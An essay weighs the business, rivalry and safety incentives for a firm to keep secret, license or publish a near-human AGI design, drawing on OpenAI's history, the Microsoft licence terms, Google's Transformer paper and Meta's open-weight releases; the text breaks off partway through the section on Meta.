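# Open-sourcing a near-human AGI design: the incentives for and against, and how large firms might respond

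## What a near-human AGI design is, and what sharing it could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most kinds of mental work, such as programming, research, writing and planning, about as well as people can. A near-human system comes close to that level but does not yet reach it. A firm that worked out how to build one could keep the method to itself, sell the use of the finished system, share the method with a chosen partner, or publish everything for anyone to copy. Its choice, and the response of other large firms if it published, would depend on money, rivalry, safety and government. Both would also depend on which parts of the system the firm would be giving away, since it could release some and keep others.

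The most capable AI systems today are large neural networks. The design of one consists of its architecture, training method, data recipe and code. The architecture is how the parts of the network connect. The training method sets the stages and settings of learning. The data recipe specifies which texts, images and exercises go into training, in what proportions and after what filtering. The code carries out the training on thousands of chips at once. Training a network according to the design produces its weights, the very large set of numbers it has learned, which a computer needs to run the model.

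### Kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that "openness" can refer to scientific ideas, source code, data, safety techniques, a system's capabilities, or the goals and plans of the organisation behind it. Each of these comes in degrees. A laboratory that publishes all its papers could go further by putting live webcams in its meeting rooms or hiring out its staff as consultants to other groups. Bostrom therefore calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", and a firm can become more open in one respect without becoming more open in the others.

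In the 2017 version, published in *Global Policy*, Bostrom asked whether each kind of openness would be good for the world, rather than whether it would benefit the firm. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. He also welcomed openness about goals and governance, since rivals who expect to share in a competitor's success have less reason to cut corners. He saw openness about capabilities as mixed, because it would help society prepare but would also show a government when and where to step in if it wanted control of the leading project. He had the strongest doubts about openness about science and source code, which could tighten the race between developers, though he added that ideas published many years before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway.

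A firm with a near-human design could thus be quite open without revealing any of the design. It could report what the system can do, how it tested the system for dangerous behaviour and what it plans to do next, while keeping the code and data recipe secret.

In *Clopen AI*, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) divided what could be shared into technical information (papers, data, source code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards). She argued that papers and data are less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct the code from them. Results in neural network papers are often hard to reproduce because they depend on the machines used and on settings that the papers leave out. Her post predates today's language models, but the point about missing settings applies to them as well. A paper that describes a near-human system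 in general terms would therefore not be a full release. A full release has to contain enough for a competent outside team to rebuild the system and then improve it.

### Why weights are not the design

OpenAI's gpt-oss models show the difference. OpenAI published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the models, run them without OpenAI's involvement and train them further for a particular task. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the information behind their architecture and training stayed private. The European Open Source AI Index, which checks separately for a model's data, weights, training code, documentation and licence, lists the base model from which OpenAI made gpt-oss as "unspecified". A developer who wants to build a better model can study and adapt gpt-oss, but still has to work out what data to collect, how to filter and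 mix it, and how to run the training.

The reverse case also exists, on a smaller scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a research project with its code in Meta's public research repository, gives the recipes and test results for 48 training runs but not the resulting weights, which were not cleared for release. Anyone who wants those models must pay for the compute (computing power) to train them again, whereas someone who receives only weights has a model but lacks some of the knowledge needed to make it.

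The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, considers releasing weights alone insufficient. Its *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that when a developer withholds data and code, its choices become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model, and those users cannot fully audit, improve or secure it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download, and an open-source model as one whose essential components come with the freedom to use, study, modify and share them, but it notes that people still disagree about which components are essential. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a small language model cheaply, uses the more useful term "open-recipe" for a release that includes the weights, the training data or a way to reconstruct it,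 the training and evaluation code, and configurations detailed enough for others to reproduce the run. This is close to what a full release of an AGI design would include.

Releasing the weights of a near-human system would probably reveal more about its design, indirectly, than releasing weights does today. Anyone who could run the weights could set the system to work on AI research, including the search for a design as good as its own. It is hard to judge how quickly this would succeed, because the research would still need chips for experiments.

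### The firm's options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of model release: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) builds on Solaiman's scheme to argue that "open or closed" is a false choice, and that the benefits and risks of a release depend on which components the developer makes public. Solaiman's levels describe access for users and the public, so they leave out private deals between two firms. The table below includes such deals because a firm with a near-human design would consider them.

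| Option | What leaves the firm | What others can then do | Can the firm reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Nothing, or only news of what the system can do | Look for the method themselves | Yes, it can open up later |
| Paid access | The system's answers; the system stays on the firm's computers | Use it on the firm's terms | Yes, by ending the service |
| Licence to one partner | Weights, design or both, under contract | The partner can run the system and, if the contract covers the design, build on it | In part: the contract can end, but the partner's engineers keep what they learned |
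| Staged or partial release | Access first and weights later, or some components without others | Depends on what is out at each stage | Only for what is not yet out |
| Open weights | The trained model | Run and adapt it without asking | No |
| Full release | The design, usually with the weights | Rebuild the system and improve it, given enough compute | No |

The order runs roughly from least to most open, but the licence is hard to place because openness depends on both how much the firm shares and with how many. The licence may give the entire design to one company, whereas open weights give the whole world only part of it.

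Paid access usually works through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. This appeals to cautious developers mainly because they keep control of the model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that a developer who discovers a fault can update or shut down a hosted system with little disruption, but can't do the same to copies on other people's machines. Customers can still copy some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation.

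The same paper describes a staged release. The developer first opens an API to trusted partners or the public, uses that period to look for dangerous abilities and perhaps do more safety training, and publishes the weights only once it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk. Recent releases have outwardly followed this pattern. According to Keenable's *Thirteen open-weight models over 30B now ship permissively*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, while another Chinese developer, Z.ai, launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June and released the weights on 16 June. Gaps of eleven days and three days leave little time for the kind of testing the paper describes, though the dates alone don't show what either firm did in between.

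Developers can also release some parts of a design and withhold others. Krakovna suggested publishing the code for the objective, the measure that a system learns to maximise, but not the code that does the optimising. Outsiders could then check what the system was trained to maximise without learning how to build it. This probably wouldn't tell them much about a modern language model, because so much of its behaviour comes from its training data.

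### What "open" models contain in 2026

When journalists and companies call a model open in 2026, they nearly always mean that its weights are available. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a recurring survey by the maker of the Firefox browser, looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

A more detailed academic audit reached much the same result. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 model releases from 17 families on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. They classed 27 releases as open-weight and 14 as reproducible, meaning that the developers had also given substantial access to code and data. The open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 criteria and the reproducible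 ones 16.07. All the reproducible releases met the criteria for access to training code and for enough information to replicate the data, but none of the open-weight releases met either. Developers stated how much data they had used for 23 of the open-weight releases, but only five open-weight releases met the criterion on how the data was acquired.

The gap between the two groups is partly a matter of definition, as the paper acknowledges, because access to code and data helped decide which group a release went into. A zero means that the public documents did not meet the criterion, though the developer may have said something on the point. Comparisons within families avoid the sorting problem and show no general movement toward fuller disclosure. Of 24 steps from one release to the next, the score fell in eleven, rose in six and stayed level in seven. The Chinese developer DeepSeek scored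 6 for three releases, then 5, 4 and 3. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and the proportion of each, but its later reports describe the data only in broader categories.

Some models have been released completely. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model from a Swiss public project, which released the weights and the training and evaluation code and identified the exact version of every dataset it used, all of them public. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that researchers at the chipmaker AMD trained on AMD hardware. They published the code, the data mixtures and checkpoints from every major stage of training. But Instella-MoE is small, with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for any given word fragment, and the report compares it with models of similar active size, not with the most capable ones. In Mozilla's ranking for 1 September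 2026, the top four models were closed, and the next four were open only in that their weights could be downloaded. So far as the public record shows, no firm has published a complete recipe for a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, so a firm that gave away a near-human design would have no direct precedent.

### A costly version and a cheap version

How much sharing the design would matter depends heavily on how much compute it takes to use. Two hypothetical versions illustrate the range. Training the high-compute version takes 5×10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations researchers count to measure compute. Training the low-compute version takes 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times less.

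The costly figure comes from a real system, xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that training it took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which makes it the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. It estimates that the run used 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost around $490 million. Both figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague, so they are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

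The cheap version would take about as much computation as DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V2 took about 10²⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly twenty times as much. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cheap version's requirement. At Grok 4's cost per operation, the cheap version would cost about a million dollars. DeepSeek-V2 was nowhere near human level across most mental work, so the cheap version assumes a large discovery about how to get more ability out of each operation. Both versions are hypothetical, and the costly one is not a forecast that a Grok-sized run would be enough for a near-human system.

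These figures leave out the sizeable costs of running the model and of the research that came before it. A design that is cheap to train could still be expensive to use at scale. Epoch AI's figures count only the final training run. It says OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but probably more compute in total once the experiments are included. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The firm that finds a near-human design pays for all its experiments, including the failed ones, while a firm that receives the published design pays for little more than the final run.

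## The case that a rich firm would keep the design and sell or license its use

People who expect a rich firm to keep its design secret argue that publishing would spare rivals the research costs the firm has already paid. A small firm might accept that in return for publicity, help from outside engineers, or the use of a larger company's computers. A firm that already has the chips and the staff needs these much less, so it would lose a lot by publishing and gain little that it could not buy.

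### How a secret design earns money

Publishing the design lowers the price the discoverer can charge for the finished service. Suppose the research cost R, the final training run costs T, and serving one subscriber for a year costs c. While the discoverer is the only seller, it can charge whatever subscribers will pay. Once the design is public, rivals can train equivalent systems for T each, and competition pushes the yearly price towards c plus each subscriber's share of T. That price covers the discoverer's running costs and training run, but none of R.

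Epoch AI puts the cost of Grok 4's training run at $490 million and OpenAI's 2025 research compute at $9 billion. The figures are for different companies, so they give only a rough idea of the scale of these costs. A firm with both costs and 100 million subscribers would need $4.90 from each subscriber to cover the training run and another $90 to cover the research. A rival that skipped the research could charge up to $90 less and still break even.

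The firm has already spent R when it decides whether to publish, so its loss from publishing is the future profit it would have earned while it stayed ahead. It would want that profit to pay for its next system, and investors would be slower to fund another discovery if the last one had earned nothing.

In practice the price would fall more slowly than this, because customers often stay with a service they know and some rivals would lack the chips to serve many people. These delays reduce what the firm would lose by publishing, but they don't give it a reason to publish. Waiting also has some value, since a firm that keeps the design secret this year can still publish it next year, after learning more about its rivals and the system's dangers.

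### Keeping the best model off the market

A developer usually earns money from a secret design by selling access to the model, but some customers use that access to compete with the developer's own products. In *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a July 2026 essay in the newsletter Big Technology, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz argues that the leading laboratories might therefore stop selling their best models.

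He thinks the right strategy depends on the size of the lead. If one or two laboratories are far ahead, they should sell the model itself at a high markup. If several laboratories are level, competition drives down the price of the raw model, so they should sell products built on it. A laboratory with a narrow lead may do best to keep its strongest model to itself and build products that competitors can't match with older technology. Kantrowitz put OpenAI and Anthropic in this last position. He thought that open-weight models from China, together with projects at Google, Meta and SpaceX that don't need to make a profit soon, had ended the prospect of one or two firms dominating.

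He saw signs of a move towards products in Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Design, and in OpenAI's ChatGPT "superapp", which includes its Codex coding tools. He also thought established software companies would be easy to compete with, because they have old products to maintain and organisations that resist change.

Kantrowitz acknowledged the main objection, that a laboratory that withheld its best model would probably destroy its income from API customers just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. He called the scenario unlikely but not impossible. He reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had rejected the idea in an interview that week. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," Altman said, adding that concentrated power over AI was "a terrifying thing".

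The case for building products in-house instead of selling access is probably stronger for a near-human system than for the models of 2026. A laboratory today can build only as many products as its staff can manage, so it gains by selling access to companies in markets it would never enter. A system that could do most of the programming, design and customer support would loosen that limit. Keeping the system in-house would still be a weak strategy for a laboratory with a narrow lead, because while it was building its products, the laboratory just behind could sell a nearly equal model to all the customers the leader had turned away and use the income to train the next one.

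Altman's denial concerns who can use the models and doesn't address who can learn how to build them. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out the company's aim to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", through easy-to-use systems with plenty of compute behind them, but it contains no promise to publish a design. Altman also writes that OpenAI may at times have to trade some of its users' freedom for society's resilience. A firm could follow all of these principles while keeping its design secret.

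### OpenAI's move from publishing to secrecy

When OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, it said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. In 2016 it told the American tax authority that regularly sharing its research was central to its mission and that it would release software under open-source licences, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI also said that it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property.

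The founders were privately discussing an end to this openness about three weeks after the announcement. Their emails became evidence in a later court case, and Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces them. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and was one of its main donors. Hassabis warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and he linked to a blog post called *Should AI Be Open?*

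Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, commented on the article the same day. He said the article's main concern was a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system's abilities grow very suddenly. If that happened and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, a laboratory that published everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

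Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a public reply to Musk's lawsuit, but the main text stopped just before this remark. On this reasoning, early openness was partly a way for a new laboratory to attract researchers. OpenAI needed help with recruiting because it had to compete with richer employers. According to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*, Sutskever testified in 2026 that Google had offered him up to $6 million a year to keep him from joining. A firm that already employs the people who made the discovery has less need to recruit by publishing it, although it still has to keep them.

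OpenAI also became more secretive partly because it needed money. In its 2024 account, OpenAI says its founders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute, which was far more than they had planned on. In total, the non-profit raised under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors. In emails that OpenAI later published, Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. The founders decided they needed a for-profit company to raise such sums, and investors in such a company expect it to own something its competitors lack. Because OpenAI closed partly for lack of money, its history is an imperfect guide to what a firm that can pay for its own training would do.

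OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. In 2019 it delayed the release of the full GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, a worry that Altman now calls misplaced. In 2020 it released GPT-3 through an API and did not publish the weights.

The clearest break came with GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave test results but withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and compute used, how OpenAI built the dataset, and the training method. It cited competition and safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that week that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. In 2018, by contrast, OpenAI had given safety as its main reason for future secrecy. Sutskever also said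 OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years. The company has since published weights for its gpt-oss models, but not the full recipe for making them.

### The promise to help a rival

Another clause in the charter could lead OpenAI to share its knowledge with a competitor. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that a race late in AGI's development would leave no time for safety precautions. The clause covers help to one project and does not mention publication, so at most it would lead to something like the private transfer of a design to a partner.

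The clause was still on OpenAI's website in a copy from 24 June 2026. Altman's principles of April 2026 don't repeat it, but they don't withdraw the charter either, and they say that OpenAI may need to work with other AGI efforts on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported the omission as a decision that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which is a stronger conclusion than the documents support.

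It's unclear whether anyone could make OpenAI keep the promise. In 2025 Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure, listed the commitment to stop and assist among the legal safeguards in the existing structure, but marked it "unknown" in the proposed one. The wording also gives OpenAI a lot of discretion, since it would judge whether a competitor shared its values, how careful the competitor was, and how close it was to AGI. There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause, even though several laboratories now claim to be approaching AGI.

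### What the trial settled about openness

Musk left OpenAI in 2018, later founded its rival xAI, and sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken its founding promises. He claimed that he had donated $38 million on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a non-profit. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence for this was unclear but sent the claim to a jury in January 2026.

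At the trial that spring, Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI had given up its commitments to open source and safety after its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk's donations came without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not name any technology that the non-profit had open-sourced (JBizNews), and Musk's side used his answer to argue that the charity was a shell. But OpenAI did publish research and software in its early years, so the answer is better evidence of gaps in Nadella's knowledge than of what the non-profit did.

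On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours. It found that he had sued after the three-year legal deadline and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise (Fortune, 2026). Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, adds that the jury was advisory and that the judge adopted its finding two days later. Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose if they found the claim too late.

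No court has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI owed anyone openness. The emails are better evidence on that question than the verdict, because they show that Musk accepted, within weeks of the launch, that OpenAI would stop sharing its science as AGI approached. That weakens his claim that he expected OpenAI to publish an AGI design, though it doesn't settle what the public or other donors understood. The case has fairly limited relevance to a firm deciding today, because a company that has never promised openness or taken donations in the name of openness would not face this kind of claim.

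### Google and the Transformer

Google is a better test of what a rich firm does, because it could always pay for its own research. Eight of its researchers published *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer. Earlier language networks mostly read text one word after another. In a Transformer, a mechanism called attention compares the words in a passage with each other directly, so many chips can do the work at the same time. This made it practical to train much larger models. The researchers also released their code.

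OpenAI built its first GPT model the next year on the Transformer, which Google had paid to develop. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became a competitor to Google's search engine, the source of much of Google's income.

Google then became more careful about publishing. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research for years, told staff that February to hold back their work until the company had turned it into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had interviewed seven current and former researchers, described a stricter system at Google DeepMind. The lab held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the lab releasing the Transformer papers now. Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it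 remained committed to publishing research and that its new rules preserved its teams' ability to do so. The account relies on unnamed people, but both reports describe tighter limits on publishing and give competition as the reason.

Google may not have lost its lead by publishing the Transformer, though that is the usual conclusion. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had already described a version of attention for translation in 2014, and other researchers might have reached the Transformer within a few years. Google gained from publication, because it used the architecture in its search engine and other groups improved it. Google also had several years to build a product like ChatGPT before OpenAI did. It announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but did not open it to the general public, so it lost part of its lead by being slow to release a product.

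Publishing the Transformer also gave away much less than releasing a complete near-human design would, since that would leave rivals very little to work out. After the Transformer, rivals still had to work out the data, the training and the scale, which took OpenAI five years from the paper to ChatGPT.

### Why it is hard to sell an idea

A firm that keeps its design could still sell it to another company for a large sum. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), by the economist Kenneth Arrow, explains why such sales are difficult. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth before seeing it, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

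A patent would protect an AGI design poorly, though it is the traditional way to publish an invention and keep the legal right to stop others from using it. Rivals could learn how the system works from the patent, and the owner would struggle to show that a company had used the method inside a private data centre, or that a slightly altered version was still the same invention. Google obtained an American patent on Transformer-style networks, but rivals have built models on the architecture for years, and Google is not publicly known to have used the patent to stop them.

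The paradox hardly arises when a firm sells access to an AI system rather than the design itself. Customers can use the system through an API and test it on real work before paying much, without learning how it was built.

A buyer that wants the design itself would need its engineers to read the recipe before it could judge what the design is worth. Testing the system shows what it can do, but not whether the training would succeed on the buyer's own chips, how much of the result depended on data that the buyer can't obtain, or how easily the design could be improved. The seller could ask for a confidentiality agreement first, but a large company with its own AI laboratory would be reluctant to sign, because if it later built something similar, it might have to prove that it hadn't used what it saw.

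Licensing the design to one closely tied partner reduces these difficulties. A partner that owns shares in the seller has a reason not to ruin its business, and a long contract lets the partner pay as the design's value becomes clear. An exclusive licence is also worth more to the partner than one its competitors could buy. However, the seller becomes dependent on a single company, which may one day want to compete with it.

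### What Microsoft licensed from OpenAI

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is the best-documented example of such a partnership, and its terms have changed a great deal since it began.

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI began in 2019 with a $1 billion investment. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* says the deal made Microsoft the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses and made Azure the only cloud service OpenAI could run on. OpenAI's announcement at the time described a more limited deal, in which OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. In 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

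Microsoft had bought rights only to "pre-AGI" technology. According to OpenAI's description of its company structure, the non-profit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A near-human system might well fall short of that definition, in which case Microsoft would have kept its rights to it.

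The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, which would free its most valuable technology from the contract, while Microsoft would benefit from a late declaration or none. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test, under which AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to earn its early investors about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to measure than human-level ability, but they are only loosely related to it.

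OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. Microsoft kept exclusive rights until the panel did so. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered systems developed after AGI. Microsoft also held about 27 percent of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake then worth about $135 billion.

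The 2025 terms also set different rights for different parts of a design. Microsoft's rights to "research", meaning the confidential methods that OpenAI used to develop its models, would end when the panel confirmed AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Research did not include the architecture, the weights or the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft kept its rights to those. So Microsoft would probably have rights to the finished system for longer than it had rights to the training method, the part it would most need to build a successor.

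Models that OpenAI kept for internal use also counted as research, so OpenAI could not keep its best model from Microsoft simply by declining to sell it, at least until Microsoft's research rights ended. A firm that wanted to follow Kantrowitz's strategy would have to check what it had already promised its partner.

Other terms were meant to protect OpenAI against a partner that had learned its methods. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration of AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. Microsoft described these thresholds as far larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. OpenAI gained permission to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. A firm that sells exclusive rights to its technology may therefore need its partner's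 consent before giving any of it away.

On 27 February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contract's definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later they announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks the AGI clause on his blog, concluded from this phrase that the clause was no longer in effect. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft for its customers, read the phrase the same way.

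| | From 2019 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Microsoft alone supplies OpenAI's technology to businesses; OpenAI runs only on Azure | Microsoft's rights and Azure's API access stay exclusive until AGI | None; OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, but its products normally reach Azure first |
| Licence to models and products | Technology before AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
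| Confidential research methods | Not stated publicly | Until confirmed AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | A share of revenue until confirmed AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |

The announcement clearly ends the link between AGI and payments, and it ends exclusivity. It leaves unclear whether Microsoft's right to the research methods still depends on AGI, and whether the expert panel still has a role. Those points determine whether Microsoft could still see how OpenAI had trained a near-human design.

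Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI gave up its share of Microsoft's revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, and Microsoft let OpenAI make deals with competitors such as Amazon. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon had already planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Microsoft had objected but had not gone to court. Ámbito attributes the strain between the companies to OpenAI's need for more computing power than Microsoft could supply.

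Exclusive licences can also bring legal trouble. According to Mondaq's commentary, the undecided part of Musk's lawsuit includes claims that the exclusive licence, together with exclusive computing arrangements, unlawfully limited competition. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is fierce, but she has not dismissed them.

Over seven years, OpenAI moved from selling through one exclusive partner towards selling through several. Throughout, it sold the use of its technology or licensed it under contract, and none of the published terms required it to make a frontier design public. This is good evidence that a firm can earn a great deal from licensing without publishing its design. It's weaker evidence that exclusive licensing is stable, because OpenAI outgrew the arrangement once its product succeeded.

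### A firm that earns its money elsewhere

The argument about falling prices applies directly to OpenAI because it sells AI. A firm that makes its money from advertising, chips, shops or cloud computing would lose much less if the price of AI fell, and some such firms would gain. A firm of this kind might not need to recover its research costs from subscribers if the system saved it enough money in its own business. Its main loss from publishing would then be the advantage of having the system while its competitors did not.

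Google's experience suggests that this advantage can be easy to overlook. In 2017 it sold advertising, not access to language models, so publishing the Transformer did not reduce its income at the time. It became cautious after another company built a product that threatened its advertising income. An ordinary discovery might threaten only some businesses, but a near-human system could be used against almost any of them, since it would do most of the mental work their staff do. A bank or a retailer with such a system would have the same reason to keep it as Kantrowitz's narrow leader, even if it never intended to sell AI.

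Some reasons for secrecy apply whatever a firm's source of income. No firm can undo publication, and a dangerous design is equally dangerous whether an advertising company or an AI laboratory releases it. Any rich firm can also hire most of the engineers it needs. But a firm that pays for its research from other profits would largely avoid two constraints that OpenAI faced, because it has no outside investors demanding exclusive rights to the technology and may not need a partner's permission.

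Microsoft could gain whether the design of OpenAI's best system stayed private or became public. In the quarter ending on 30 September 2026 it received $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI, nearly 11 percent of its revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Some of this was a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20 percent, and the rest was payment for cloud services. If the design became public, OpenAI would probably sell less, and Microsoft would receive less from the revenue share. But other companies would need computing power to run their own copies, and some would rent it from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of the $10 billion came from the revenue share and how much from cloud services, so an outsider can't tell which effect would be larger.

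## The case that a rich firm would give the design away

A firm might publish a near-human AGI design because it expects to earn more from its other products once AI is cheap. It might also believe that a powerful system is safer when many people have it than when one company controls it. Meta has given both reasons for releasing its models. Its record helps show how much these reasons still influence a rich firm once a model becomes valuable.

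### Making a rival's product free

Economists call two products complements if people buy more of one when the other becomes cheaper. Chips are a complement to AI models, because a company that downloads a model for free still needs chips to run it. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach ore in deposits it already owns. The company profits from the method even if competitors copy it, though usually less than if competitors had to license it.

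A firm could roughly estimate whether publishing would be profitable. Suppose cheap AI leads customers to buy ΔQ more units of the complement, each unit earns a profit of m, and the firm supplies a share s of that market. The firm would gain s × m × ΔQ from publishing, so publishing is worthwhile only if this exceeds π, the profit it would have made by selling the AI itself. If the extra demand were worth $10 billion a year in profit, a chipmaker with 80 percent of its market would gain $8 billion. A cloud company with 20 percent would gain $2 billion, and its competitors would collect the rest without having paid for the research.

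Chipmakers therefore have the clearest motive. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* lists Nvidia among the companies that have supported open models. A chipmaker would probably prefer a full release over open weights alone, because other firms would then buy chips to train their own versions as well as to run them.

Meta earns its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land. A 1% increase would add about $590 million a quarter, more than Epoch AI's estimate of what Grok 4's training run cost. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article about the Muse Spark 1.1 model, points out that Meta can pay for AI out of this income, while some of its competitors depend on subscriptions and API sales. Zuckerberg presented the model's low price as an attack on other laboratories' high margins. Giving a model away puts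 even more pressure on those margins, and TIME reported that Meta's earlier open releases had already put its competitors under financial pressure.

This motive is much weaker for an advertising company such as Meta if it alone has a near-human design. Publishing would hurt the laboratories that sell AI, but it would also give the same system to Google and Amazon, which compete with Meta for advertisers. Publishing makes more sense as a defence, when a rival already has a nearly equal system that the company would otherwise have to rent.

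### Becoming the standard

When Meta released its Llama 3.1 models in July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that the company was taking steps towards "open-source AI becoming the industry standard" (Fortune, 2025). Owning the standard saves a company money because outside programmers write tools for it, chipmakers adjust their hardware to it, and new employees already know how to use it. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, so it would save billions if outsiders found a way to run the models 10 percent more cheaply. He also wanted to avoid depending on another company's platform, the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's rules for the iPhone.

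Some of this help arrives quickly. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven widely used programs that could run the model on release day, with optimisations for AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia chips.

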